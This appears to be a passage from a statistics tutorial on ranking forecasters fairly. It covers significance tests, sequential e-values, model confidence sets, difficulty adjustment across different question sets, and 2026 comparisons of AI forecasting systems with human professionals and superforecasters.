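Suppose that every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening. Forecaster A always says 70% and forecaster B always says 60%. If the event happens, A's Brier penalty is 0.09 and B's is 0.16. If it doesn't, A's is 0.49 and B's is 0.36. B's penalty minus A's is therefore 0.07 or −0.13, and on average it is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The standard deviation of this score difference is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.092, which is about nine times the expected gap. B ranks ahead of A whenever the event happens on fewer than 65% of the questions, which has about a 22% chance of occurring over 50 questions.

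Over n independent questions, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.092/√n. With about 320 questions, the expected gap of 0.01 equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level. A then has only about a 50% chance of a significant lead, because the observed gap is about as likely to fall below 0.01 as above it. An 80% chance (80% power) requires about 660 questions.

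It takes more questions to tell forecasters apart when their forecasts are closer. The expected gap is the square of B's error, while the standard deviation is proportional to the error, so halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed.

| B says | Expected gap | Standard deviation | Questions for 1.96 standard errors | Questions for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.183 | 80 | 160 |
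| 60% | 0.01 | 0.092 | 320 | 660 |
| 65% | 0.0025 | 0.046 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 68% | 0.0004 | 0.018 | 8,100 | 16,500 |

Changing the rule doesn't help much. With the logarithmic score, the gap between 70% and 60% reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 340 questions.

### Why the differences come first

These numbers apply when the evaluator subtracts one penalty from the other on each question and measures how much the differences vary. Comparing two separate averages takes many more questions. The standard deviation is 0.183 for A's penalties and 0.092 for B's. If A and B had each answered a different set of these questions, the gap would have reached 1.96 standard errors only at about 1,600 questions each. When both answer the same questions, they share much of the luck, and subtraction removes the shared part. Subtraction is even more useful on real questions, because they also differ in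 difficulty. The next section covers methods for unequal question sets.

For the same reason, two forecasters' error bars can overlap even when the difference between their scores is statistically significant. After 660 questions, the 95% interval is about ±0.014 for A's mean score and ±0.007 for B's. The means differ by 0.01, so the intervals overlap, but the mean per-question difference is 2.8 standard errors from zero.

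Questions that resolve together provide less evidence than their number suggests. If score differences within groups of m questions have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is larger than it would be for independent questions by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose 660 questions come in groups of ten, each group about one election, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3. This multiplies the variance of the average score difference by 3.7, so the 660 questions give about as much information as 180 independent ones. Daily forecasts have a similar problem. If each day's score difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the next day's, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on, three days give about as much information as one independent day.

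### Two classical tests

Diebold and Mariano published the best-known test for comparing two forecasters in 1995. It divides the mean score difference by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. For independent questions, this is the calculation above with the standard deviation estimated from the data. In the five-day rain example, Anna's lead over Ben is 0.092 with a standard error of 0.138, so it is only two-thirds of a standard error. For a time series, the test replaces the variance of the differences with

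γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

where γ₀ is the variance and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart.

The test's null hypothesis is that the expected score difference is zero. The test assumes the differences are stationary, meaning their average and correlations don't change over time. This assumption is doubtful if one forecaster is learning faster than the other.

A permutation test is an alternative. If A and B are interchangeable, swapping their names on any question only changes the sign of the score difference. The evaluator flips the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the mean difference is at least as large as the one observed. The null hypothesis is that a difference of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative, which is a stronger claim than that the mean difference is zero.

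Giacomini and White's 2006 test has a different null hypothesis, that the expected difference was zero every time, given what was known when the forecasts were made. Suppose A is better by 0.02 every summer and B is better by 0.02 every winter. The average difference over a year is zero, so Diebold and Mariano's hypothesis is true, but Giacomini and White's is false because the season predicts which will do better. This matters to someone choosing which forecast to use tomorrow, though the two would still tie in a ranking over the whole year. The test allows conditions to change over time, but it requires forecasting models that learn from a fixed number of past observations, and a limit on how long the effects of past events can last.

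### The cost of looking early

Both tests require the evaluator to fix the number of questions in advance, but people check leaderboards every week and announce a winner when the lead looks convincing. If two forecasters are equally good, and someone tests at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of declaring a false winner is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue indefinitely.

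E-values avoid this problem. An e-value can be thought of as the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis, at odds that would give no expected profit if the hypothesis were true. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks the total. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, and one divided by an e-value is a conservative p-value (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021, *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*).

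In the example with A and B, B has the better expected Brier score only if the event's chance is below 65%. A gambler who thinks A is better can make a bet that multiplies their money by 0.70/0.65 whenever the event happens and by 0.30/0.35 whenever it doesn't. On average, the bet breaks even if the true chance is 65% and loses money if it is lower. If the true chance is 70%, the gambler will reach $20 after about 540 questions on average. That is close to the 520 questions that an ordinary one-sided test needs for 80% power, but only because this gambler knew the best stake. In practice, the gambler has to guess it or learn it from earlier questions.

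### Better once, or better on average?

*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops e-values for comparing two forecasters and applies them to rain forecasts for Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich. The null hypothesis is that one forecaster is at least as good as the other in expectation on every question. Rejecting it shows only that the other forecaster was better in expectation on at least one question.

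*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) gives an example of how testing whether one forecaster is at least as good as another every day can mislead. Suppose A's expected penalty is higher than B's by 1 on most days, but lower by 0.1 every Sunday. The hypothesis that B is at least as good every day is false, and a gambler who bets against it only on Sundays will eventually become rich. A powerful test will therefore reject it, even though B is much the better forecaster. Choe and Ramdas accept that the hypothesis makes sense in some cases, such as when one data scientist builds two models and gives the second more information. Hardly anyone would believe it about unrelated forecasters.

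Their own method estimates the average expected score difference over all the questions so far. It produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with one after each question. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true average at that point. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only for one sample size chosen in advance. In their simulations, the chance that the ordinary interval had missed the true average at least once rose far above 5% and kept growing, while their main confidence sequence never missed.

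The method makes no assumptions about how the outcomes arise, and both forecasters can change freely. It requires a known limit on the score differences. Differences in the Brier score have one, but differences in the logarithmic score don't, so Choe and Ramdas either cap the logarithmic score, which makes it improper, or use a rescaled version of the difference.

The intervals are also wider. In the simplest case, with normally distributed differences and a known variance, a formula in the paper gives intervals at least 1.55 times as wide as ordinary ones. The example with A and B would then need about 770 questions instead of 320.

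| Method | Null hypothesis | Valid if the evaluator stops at any time? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diebold and Mariano | The expected score difference is zero, and constant over time | no |
| Giacomini and White | Given what was known beforehand, the expected difference is zero on every question | no |
| Henzi and Ziegel | A is not better than B on any question | yes |
| Choe and Ramdas | A is not better than B on average at any point so far | yes |

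### Ten years of baseball

Choe and Ramdas used their method to compare the website FiveThirtyEight with the betting market as forecasters of all 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They converted the market's closing odds to probabilities.

After the last game, the 95% confidence sequence put FiveThirtyEight's mean Brier score between 0.0006 and 0.0027 worse than the market's. The e-value was 2,979, so $1 staked against the hypothesis that FiveThirtyEight was at least as good as the market on average would have grown to at least $2,979. The market's lead became clear after about 10,000 games, or four seasons.

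The market's lead over FiveThirtyEight is real but small, with the middle of the interval at 0.0016. If the market's probabilities were exactly right, a typical error of four percentage points in FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would produce that gap. Small gaps matter more in baseball than they would elsewhere because its games are hard to predict. A forecaster who always said 50% scored worse than the market by between 0.0071 and 0.0112. Going by the middles of the two intervals, FiveThirtyEight achieved about four-fifths of the market's improvement over that forecaster.

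This ranking holds for the average over ten years. It does not show that the market was better every season or for every team, and Choe and Ramdas leave those comparisons for later work.

### Sets of forecasters that may be the best

The number of pairwise tests grows quickly with the number of forecasters. Ten forecasters make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

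Hansen and colleagues introduced the model confidence set in 2011 to handle this. An evaluator tests whether all the forecasters are equally good. If the test rejects equality, the evaluator removes the worst forecaster and tests the rest, repeating this until the test no longer rejects. The remaining set contains all of the best forecasters with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A smaller set means the data distinguish the forecasters more clearly, but any forecaster still in the set could be the best.

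The original version needs a fixed sample size and stationary score differences. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, replace its tests with e-values and confidence sequences, so an evaluator can update the set after every outcome. They distinguish three meanings of "best":

- having the lowest expected penalty on every question
- having the lowest average expected penalty at every point since the start
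- having the lowest average expected penalty up to now, which allows the best forecaster to change.

One simulation compared 49 forecasters over 1,000 outcomes. One forecaster was ideal, and the others had errors in the mean, the variance or both. The set never excluded the ideal forecaster, but at the end it still contained 8.4 forecasters on average. Some rivals were very close to ideal. One with the correct mean but a variance 20% too large had an expected CRPS only 0.2% worse than the ideal forecaster's. Applying the original method repeatedly left smaller sets, but they contained the ideal forecaster only about 80% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

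Arnold and colleagues then looked at six models' one-week-ahead forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths, from June 2020 to March 2024. They scored four quantiles separately, on a log scale. Two ensembles that combined many teams' forecasts stayed in the set throughout. One used only the ten models with the best recent scores, but the data were never enough to tell it apart from the one that used them all. The epidemiological model PSI-draft dropped out earlier than a naive baseline centred on the previous week's deaths. Another, MOBS-gleam, would probably not have dropped out until about the end of 2021, a year and a half into the record.

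Arnold and colleagues used the first meaning of "best" because they expected the ensembles to be better every week. So, as in the Sunday example, exclusion shows only that a model was not the best every week. It doesn't prove that the model was worse on average, although PSI-draft's early exclusion at all four quantiles makes that likely.

Their other study used the third meaning, and the best forecasters did change. It compared the CRPS of nine wind-gust forecasts (a raw ensemble and eight ways of correcting it) at 166 German weather stations from 2016 to 2023. When scores were averaged over all stations, two neural networks stayed in the set throughout, and the raw ensemble left first. The set was less stable at individual stations. At 55 of them, some methods dropped out and came back towards the end, after the German weather service had updated the underlying weather model in February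 2021. At another 55, at least one method kept leaving and returning. A single test at the end of the record would have missed these changes.

### Ranges of ranks

A leaderboard can also report a range for each forecaster's rank. If 20 forecasters compete, and three are demonstrably better than Dana and ten demonstrably worse, her rank is from 4th to 10th. To be 95% confident that all 20 ranges are correct, the evaluator has to allow for 190 pairwise comparisons. The simplest correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.65 standard errors. Two forecasters like A and B would then need about 1,100 questions instead of 320 before their expected gap reached the threshold.

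Ranges of ranks are often wide at the top of a leaderboard, where forecasters tend to have similar scores. These ranges are more informative than the ranks alone, since the difference between second and ninth place may be due to chance alone.

### Why the winner's score flatters the winner

Suppose 100 equally skilled forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and luck makes each one's penalty differ from the field's average with a standard deviation of 0.092 per question. The standard deviation of each forecaster's average difference over all the questions is then 0.0092. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from the average, so the winner will beat the field's average by about 0.023 without being any better than the others. That is more than twice the real gap between A and B. The winner's lead would be about 0.014 with ten forecasters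 and about 0.030 with a thousand.

Suppose one of the 100 forecasters really is better than the others by 0.01. If their luck is independent, this forecaster has only about a 10% chance of finishing first.

In most competitions, skill varies too. If true skill has a standard deviation of τ across the field and the luck in a mean score has a standard deviation of s, the best estimate of a forecaster's true lead over the average is the observed lead multiplied by

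τ² / (τ² + s²)

assuming that both follow normal distributions. With τ = 0.01 and s = 0.0092, this factor is 0.54. The winner among 100 forecasters would typically lead the average by 0.034, of which only about 0.018 would be skill. More questions reduce s and bring the factor closer to 1.

The same bias appears whenever someone tries many versions of a model and reports the best score. The simplest remedy is to choose the best version using one set of questions and measure its skill on another.

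### Professionals against bots in 2026

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a tournament series in which AI bots compete with each other and with professional human forecasters. Its main comparison is between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus picks the bots by their scores on questions that the professionals don't answer, then compares the teams on the questions they share, so a bot's luck during selection doesn't inflate its team's result.

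The bot team's head-to-head score on a question is its logarithmic score minus the professionals', multiplied by 100. If a yes/no question resolves "yes", this equals 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability to the professionals'. A lead of one point means a team typically gave about 1% more probability to what happened, such as 70.7% instead of 70%.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The table shows their lead in every season that had this comparison. The last interval is approximated from the p-value, and the others come from the spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

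| Season | Professionals' lead (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.3 | −6 to 6.5 |

The bots clearly improved between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The lead over them shrank by almost 19 points, which is about four standard errors. It changed by one more point from spring to summer (p = 0.784), but we can't tell from that change whether the bots are still catching up.

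The summer p-value means that if the teams were exactly equal, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in 93.5% of such seasons. It is not the probability that the teams are equal. The result is also compatible with a lead of several points for either team. If the true lead were 0.26 points, reaching significance would take more than 500 times as many questions.

People often describe results like this as parity. In August 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on ForecastBench, by which it meant they were "statistically indistinguishable". Parity in this sense is easiest to reach with few questions. After 50 questions, A and B from the start of this section would be statistically indistinguishable almost 90% of the time, even though one is exactly right and the other is always off by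 ten percentage points.

To show that two forecasters are nearly equal, an evaluator has to choose in advance the largest gap that would not matter, then check that the data rule out anything larger. Evaluators usually do this by checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin in either direction. For the summer season, the interval runs from about −5 to 5.6 points, so the data would support equality to within ten points but not to within three. They also rule out a professional lead as large as the 20-point lead of 2025.

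The choice of hypothesis also mattered in the spring season. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions. A test that only counted wins would give a p-value of about 0.01 in their favour. The difference in mean score was far from significant, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Under a proper score, the mean is the right comparison. Counting wins would favour overconfident forecasters, like the one in the first section who said 90% when the chance of rain was 70%.

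Metaculus also ranks the professionals and bots individually. In the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. The bots' gains may reflect progress, but the number of bots also grew from 173 to 274, while the number of professionals stayed at ten. With more bots, it is more likely that one will rank near the top by luck.

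## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A longer track record reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't correct for one forecaster having easier questions than another. Suppose half of the events on a platform have a 95% chance of happening and the other half have a 50% chance. Olga forecasts every event and always gives its exact probability. Her expected Brier score is 0.0475 on the likely events and 0.25 on the others, a mean of 0.149. Pavel forecasts only the likely events and says 85% each time. His expected score is 0.0475 + 0.10², or 0.058. He ranks far ahead of Olga, and more questions of the same kind would make his lead more certain, even though his forecasts are always off by ten percentage points and hers are exact.

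The entropy of the questions contributes to each forecaster's score, and it cancels out of a ranking only if everyone answers the same questions. It accounts for all of Olga's score of 0.149 but only 0.0475 of Pavel's 0.058.

On the likely events, which both forecast, Olga is ahead by 0.01. But as the number of forecasters grows, the set of questions they all answered can shrink to nothing. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of financial analysts who cover either car makers or telecommunications companies. The two groups have no questions in common, so a difference in their scores may only show that one industry is more predictable.

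### Skill scores

Meteorologists often adjust for difficulty with a skill score:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's mean score / baseline's mean score on the same questions)

A higher skill score is better, and zero means no improvement on the baseline. The adjustment works only if the baseline does worse on harder questions. A baseline that assigns 50% to every event scores 0.25 on every question, so Pavel stays ahead. A baseline that assigns 90% to the likely events and 50% to the others has an expected score of 0.15 on Olga's questions and 0.05 on Pavel's. Dividing the expected scores gives Olga a skill of about 0.01 and Pavel −0.15, which correctly ranks Olga ahead.

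As an earlier section explained, dividing by a baseline's score is improper, and the effect is strongest when there are few questions. Suppose there is only one question and the baseline forecast is 80%. The baseline's penalty is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so dividing by it multiplies the forecaster's penalty by 25 in the first case and by about 1.6 in the second. A forecaster who believes the probability is 50% gets the best expected skill score by reporting 94%. A baseline of 50% avoids this problem only because it ignores the question's difficulty.

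### Subtracting the crowd's score

Subtraction keeps the score proper, as long as the subtracted amount depends only on the outcome and other people's forecasts. Metaculus's peer score works this way. With lower scores better, it is

peer score = 100 × (own logarithmic score − mean logarithmic score of the other forecasters)

Metaculus reverses the sign. Its baseline score instead compares each forecast with a fixed reference, 50% for a yes/no question. This makes the score easier to read but doesn't adjust for differences in difficulty among yes/no questions, so Pavel would still beat Olga.

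If P is the forecast, C the crowd's forecast and Q the true distribution, the expected difference between their penalties is

d(P, Q) − d(C, Q)

Subtracting the crowd's score removes the entropy but leaves the crowd's own error. Suppose the crowd says 90% for the likely events and 50% for the others. Relative to the crowd, Olga's expected Brier score is −0.00125 and Pavel's is +0.0075. Skipping the 50% events would have improved Olga's relative score to −0.0025 without improving her forecasts, because nobody could beat the crowd on those events.

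Relative scores favour people who pick questions that the crowd gets wrong. They also depend on who else took part, since a crowd of beginners is easier to beat than one of professionals.

### Three forecasters with gaps

Eva, Finn and Grace each choose which of four sets of questions to answer. Each set is large enough that luck has little effect on the scores. The table gives their mean Brier scores, with a dash for each set a forecaster didn't answer.

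| Forecaster | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Raw mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eva | – | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.250 |
| Finn | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.29 | – | 0.173 |
| Grace | 0.13 | 0.18 | – | – | 0.155 |

Grace has the best raw mean and Eva the worst. But Eva beats Finn by 0.04 on both question sets they share, and Finn beats Grace by 0.04 on both sets they share.

A two-way fixed effects model uses these overlaps. It assumes that

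score = forecaster effect + question effect + chance

and chooses the effects that fit the observed scores best. In this table, it finds that Finn is 0.04 worse than Eva and Grace 0.08 worse. It estimates that if all three had answered everything, they would have scored 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28.

Subtracting the average score of everyone who answered each set also gives the right order, with −0.02 for Eva, 0 for Finn and +0.03 for Grace. But it understates the gaps because the comparison group changes. Nobody else answered set 4, so Eva gets no credit for it.

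The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where teams joined late or skipped weeks and states, compared its models in pairs. For each pair, it divided one model's mean score by the other's on the forecasts that both had made. The geometric mean of a model's ratios is its relative skill, which the Hub then divided by the relative skill of a baseline model. Eva's ratios are 0.175/0.215 against Finn and 0.10/0.18 against Grace. Each forecaster also has a ratio of 1 with themselves. The geometric means are then 0.77 for Eva, 0.97 for Finn and 1.34 for Grace, which is again the right order. This method assumes that the ratio between two forecasters' scores, rather than the difference, would be about the same on other questions. It can't directly compare two forecasters who have no forecasts in common.

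### When people choose what they know

All these adjustments can fail if people choose questions they know more about. Suppose sets 1 and 2 are about medicine and Grace is a doctor. She scores 0.03 and 0.08 on them instead of 0.13 and 0.18. She would have scored 0.40 and 0.61 on sets 3 and 4, but she leaves those out.

The fixed effects model now estimates that Grace would have averaged 0.18 over all four sets, ahead of Eva's 0.20 and Finn's 0.24. Subtracting the average and comparing in pairs also put her first. Her real average would have been 0.28, the worst of the three. The model fits every observed score exactly, so checking its errors would not reveal the problem, which shows up only in the missing scores.

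Grace's rank is still useful to someone who wants a forecast about medicine. It is misleading only when read as a claim about forecasting in general. Organisers can support that broader claim by assigning questions at random or requiring everyone to answer a common set.

### Item response models

Item response models come from educational testing, where they put students who took different tests on a common scale. They allow questions to differ in how well they separate strong forecasters from weak ones, as well as in difficulty. In Bo and colleagues' version, the chance that forecaster i gets Brier score s on event j is proportional to

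exp[aⱼ(1 − s)(θᵢ − bⱼ − ρₛ)]

where θᵢ is the forecaster's expertise, bⱼ is the event's difficulty, aⱼ is how strongly the event separates levels of expertise, and ρₛ is a constant for each possible score. Forecasts are rounded to six values to keep the number of scores small. For a given set of events, the expertise estimate depends only on the sum of the forecaster's Brier scores, each multiplied by aⱼ. It is in effect a Brier score that counts the more informative events more heavily.

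Bo and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical tournament whose participants chose which questions to answer. About two-thirds of the possible forecaster-event pairs had no forecast. The researchers first studied 241 very active forecasters and 157 events, with 8% of the pairs missing, and then 393 forecasters and 244 events, with 40% missing. In the larger set, their model's estimates of expertise had a correlation of −0.81 with mean Brier scores, so the two measures largely agreed. The model is much more complicated than averaging Brier scores but predicted later performance only slightly better. Its estimates from the first three years explained 39% of the variation in 130 forecasters' Brier scores the following year, compared with 37% for their past Brier scores.

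In simulations, the model estimated expertise well even when many forecasts were missing. The correlation between true and estimated expertise was 0.97 with complete data. Removing 80% of the forecasts lowered it to 0.88 if the gaps were random and to 0.85 if they depended on the forecasters' overall expertise. But these simulations did not include forecasters like Grace, who choose the particular events they know most about.

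The model gives little weight to some surprises. It fitted 22 of the 157 events poorly, and an unusually large share of these were changes from the status quo. Their average weight was 0.3, compared with 2.3 for all events. If an event's weight depends on how it turns out, the weighted score is improper. Suppose an event's weight is 2.3 if nothing changes and 0.3 if something does. A forecaster who believes there is a 10% chance of change then gets the best expected score by reporting 1.4%.

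In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues model forecasts instead of their scores. They convert the probability given to the actual outcome to an unbounded scale, then model it as a function of the forecaster's ability, the question and the time left until the answer is known. For 241 forecasters and 133 questions, the rank correlation between ability and the mean Brier score was only −0.43. With the median Brier score it was −0.84, because a few terrible forecasts have little effect on either the ability measure or the median. They acknowledge that their ability measure isn't proper. It behaves like absolute error, and it favoured people who made extreme forecasts.

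Merkle and colleagues' measure of ability was more stable than the Brier score. Ability estimated from ten forecasts had an average correlation of 0.73 with ability estimated from 66 new ones, while the equivalent correlation for Brier scores was 0.48. But a measure can be stable without measuring the right thing, and in Bo and colleagues' comparison, Merkle and colleagues' estimates explained only 7% of the variation in the next year's Brier scores.

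Models like these also need a chain of shared questions that connects all the forecasters. Merkle and colleagues suggest giving newcomers some practice questions that everyone else has answered. The models assume that whether someone skipped a question is unrelated to how well they would have forecast it, which Merkle and colleagues think is unlikely to be true of the full tournament. A more complex model could estimate each person's tendency to answer as well as their ability, but it would need assumptions about how the two are related.

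### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench can't give every forecaster the same questions, because new AI systems keep arriving and may have access to the answers to old questions. In the first comparison, reported in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), expert humans beat the best AI model on a common sample of 200 questions. The benchmark has since released 500 new yes/no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Software generates the rest from datasets, for example questions about whether an inflation measure will rise.

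Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe how the benchmark now adjusts for difficulty. Each forecaster's score is, apart from a constant that is the same for everyone,

mean of (Brier score − question difficulty)

For dataset questions, a two-way fixed effects model estimates the difficulty. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the market price's Brier score. The final ranking gives the two sets of questions equal weight.

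The fixed effects model assumes that each forecaster's skill stays constant, which is doubtful for an AI model whose knowledge is going out of date. ForecastBench therefore excludes AI models from its estimates of question difficulty once more than a year has passed since their training data ended. The market adjustment assumes that the markets were equally accurate on everyone's questions. If markets have improved since 2024, today's AI systems face a tougher standard than the superforecasters did.

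In the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.81 for peer scores, 0.78 for a skill score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's code and data. Dominus also found that the market adjustment isn't neutral in practice. When the market's penalty on a question was 0.1 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher, so answering hard questions tended to improve a forecaster's relative score. But the superforecasters' mix of questions hardly affected their result.

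ForecastBench requires an AI system to answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on its leaderboard, and counts each skipped question as a forecast of 50%. A system that averages a Brier score of 0.10 on the questions it answers and skips the other 5% gets a raw mean of 0.1075. This discourages skipping easy questions, but skipping does not affect the score on questions where the system would have forecast 50% anyway.

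### AI systems and superforecasters in 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first from a named team to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard covering only dataset questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

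The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in July 2024. An AI system from 2026 shares no questions with them, so the comparison depends on market prices and, for dataset questions, a chain of older AI models. Error can build up along this chain. If each of five links had an independent standard error of 0.005, the combined standard error would be 0.011, more than half of the 0.017 gap that Kučinskas and colleagues reported between superforecasters and the best AI systems earlier in the year.

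The Forecasting Research Institute warned that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and said that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to comparing improving AI systems with a human record that has not been updated since 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. Metaculus's FutureEval avoids the problem by giving professionals and bots the same questions at the same time, and Wilson found no significant difference between those two groups either. The two comparisons make a large human lead on questions like these unlikely.

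The human record on market questions is also short. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and these counted as much in their overall score as 521 dataset questions. Their mean Brier score on the 57 was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market, so their adjusted score was −0.017. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.022 on a more recent set of questions.

Everyone saw a market price from ten days before the forecasts were due, so they could score well by copying it. GPT-4.5 was the best AI model on market questions in autumn 2025. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Dominus compared 527 entries with the prices they were given and found that 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better after correction for the number of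 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to being significantly better, and each was when tested alone.

Published scores from different dates are not comparable either. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3% to 75.6%, although they had made no new forecasts. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of the market questions to every adjusted score, and that average had risen by 37% as newer questions resolved. The increase affected every forecaster in the same way and did not change their ranking.

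### When the forecasts were made

Two people who answer the same question can still face different tasks if one answers later. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days. The chance of "yes" is 50% for the first 50 days, and then news moves it to either 90% or 10%. Someone who always reports the correct probability has an expected Brier score of 0.25 in the first half and 0.09 in the second, or 0.17 overall. Someone who joins on day 51 and reports 80% or 20% instead has an expected score of 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better, even though their forecasts are less accurate.

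In Merkle and colleagues' data, all but one of the 133 questions became easier to forecast as they neared their end. Their model accounts for this with a term that decays with the number of days left, so an early mistake counts less against a forecaster than a late one.

Good Judgment Open handles timing by comparing forecasts day by day. Its Accuracy Score is

(own mean daily Brier score − crowd's median Brier score, averaged over the same days) × share of days with an active forecast

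If the crowd always gives the correct probability, the person who updates correctly scores 0 and the latecomer scores 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which now puts them in the right order. But the factor of 0.5 halves the latecomer's penalty, and the next section covers how competitors can exploit such rules.

*Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* argues that the Accuracy Score still doesn't account enough for timing, and proposes a Quality Score that also depends on when people made their bad forecasts.

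Averaging over a question's life also rewards forecasters for updating. Someone who correctly says 50% on day 1 and never updates it has an average expected Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.17 for the person who updates. Their judgment on day 1 was identical, so the whole difference comes from following the news. Averaging suits the evaluation of a service that publishes daily forecasts, but an evaluator who wants to compare foresight should score everyone's forecasts at the same fixed moment.

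### Questions still open at the cut-off

Evaluators often publish a ranking before all the questions have resolved, and scoring only the resolved ones can bias the ranking. Suppose a platform asks whether each of 1,000 events will happen within ten years. Each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the decade. After one year, about 20 questions have resolved, all of them "yes", because a question can resolve "no" only at the deadline. A forecaster who said 20% for every question has a mean Brier score of 0.64, and one who said 60% has 0.16. After ten years, their expected scores will be 0.16 and 0.32.

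The simplest remedy is to score a question only after its original deadline has passed, even if it resolved early. The deadline was known in advance, so this selection doesn't favour either answer. However, long-term questions then don't count for years.

The ForecastBench (2025) leaderboard instead scored open market questions against the crowd's current forecast until they resolved. If that forecast c averages out to the true probability q, the expected penalty for saying p is

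(p − q)² + variance of c

The variance replaces the usual entropy, q(1 − q), and is often much smaller. If q is 50% and the crowd will later say either 40% or 60%, the variance is 0.01 and the entropy is 0.25. Forecasters with many open questions would therefore look better than those whose questions had resolved, unless the evaluator adjusted for this. The method also rewards agreeing with the crowd when the crowd is wrong.

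A forecast of when something will happen contains more information, because it gives a probability for every date. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* shows how to use the part of the forecast before the cut-off. Its simulated forecasters, including the well-informed Hannah and the pessimist Penny from an earlier section, predict how many months a product will last. After four months, 21% of the products have failed. If the evaluator scores only the failed products, Penny's mean CRPS is 0.237 and Hannah's is 0.315, so Penny ranks above Hannah.

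The solution is to score the forecasts for every product with the threshold-weighted CRPS, giving equal weight to all times before the cut-off and none to later ones. At the cut-off, the evaluator knows whether each product had failed by each earlier time, so no outcome is missing. With a cut-off of six months, Hannah scores 0.232 and Penny 0.275, where lower is better. Hannah also ranks first under the censored likelihood score, the logarithmic counterpart of the threshold-weighted CRPS.

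The choice of cut-off can still change how imperfect forecasters rank. Omar, the optimist, beats the less informed Muli with a six-month cut-off, 0.380 to 0.440 (lower is better), but loses with a twelve-month cut-off, 0.943 to 0.920. The paper also proves that these methods work for forecasts of a median or another quantile, but that no score can work this way for forecasts of an expected failure time, because the expected time depends on what happens after the cut-off.

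In medical studies, the cut-off varies because patients leave at different times. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, apply each patient's cut-off to the forecast and the outcome before scoring. If a patient has the event at time y, the researchers may not know how much longer that patient would have stayed in the study. They therefore average over the possible leaving times. For the CRPS, this gives

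∫ F(s)² ds, for s from 0 to y, plus ∫ (G(s)/G(y)) × (1 − F(s))² ds, for s above y

where F(s) is the forecast probability of the event by time s, and G(s) is the probability that a patient stays in the study beyond time s. For a patient who leaves at time y without having had the event, only the first integral applies. The evaluator has to estimate G separately from the forecasts and use the same G for everyone.

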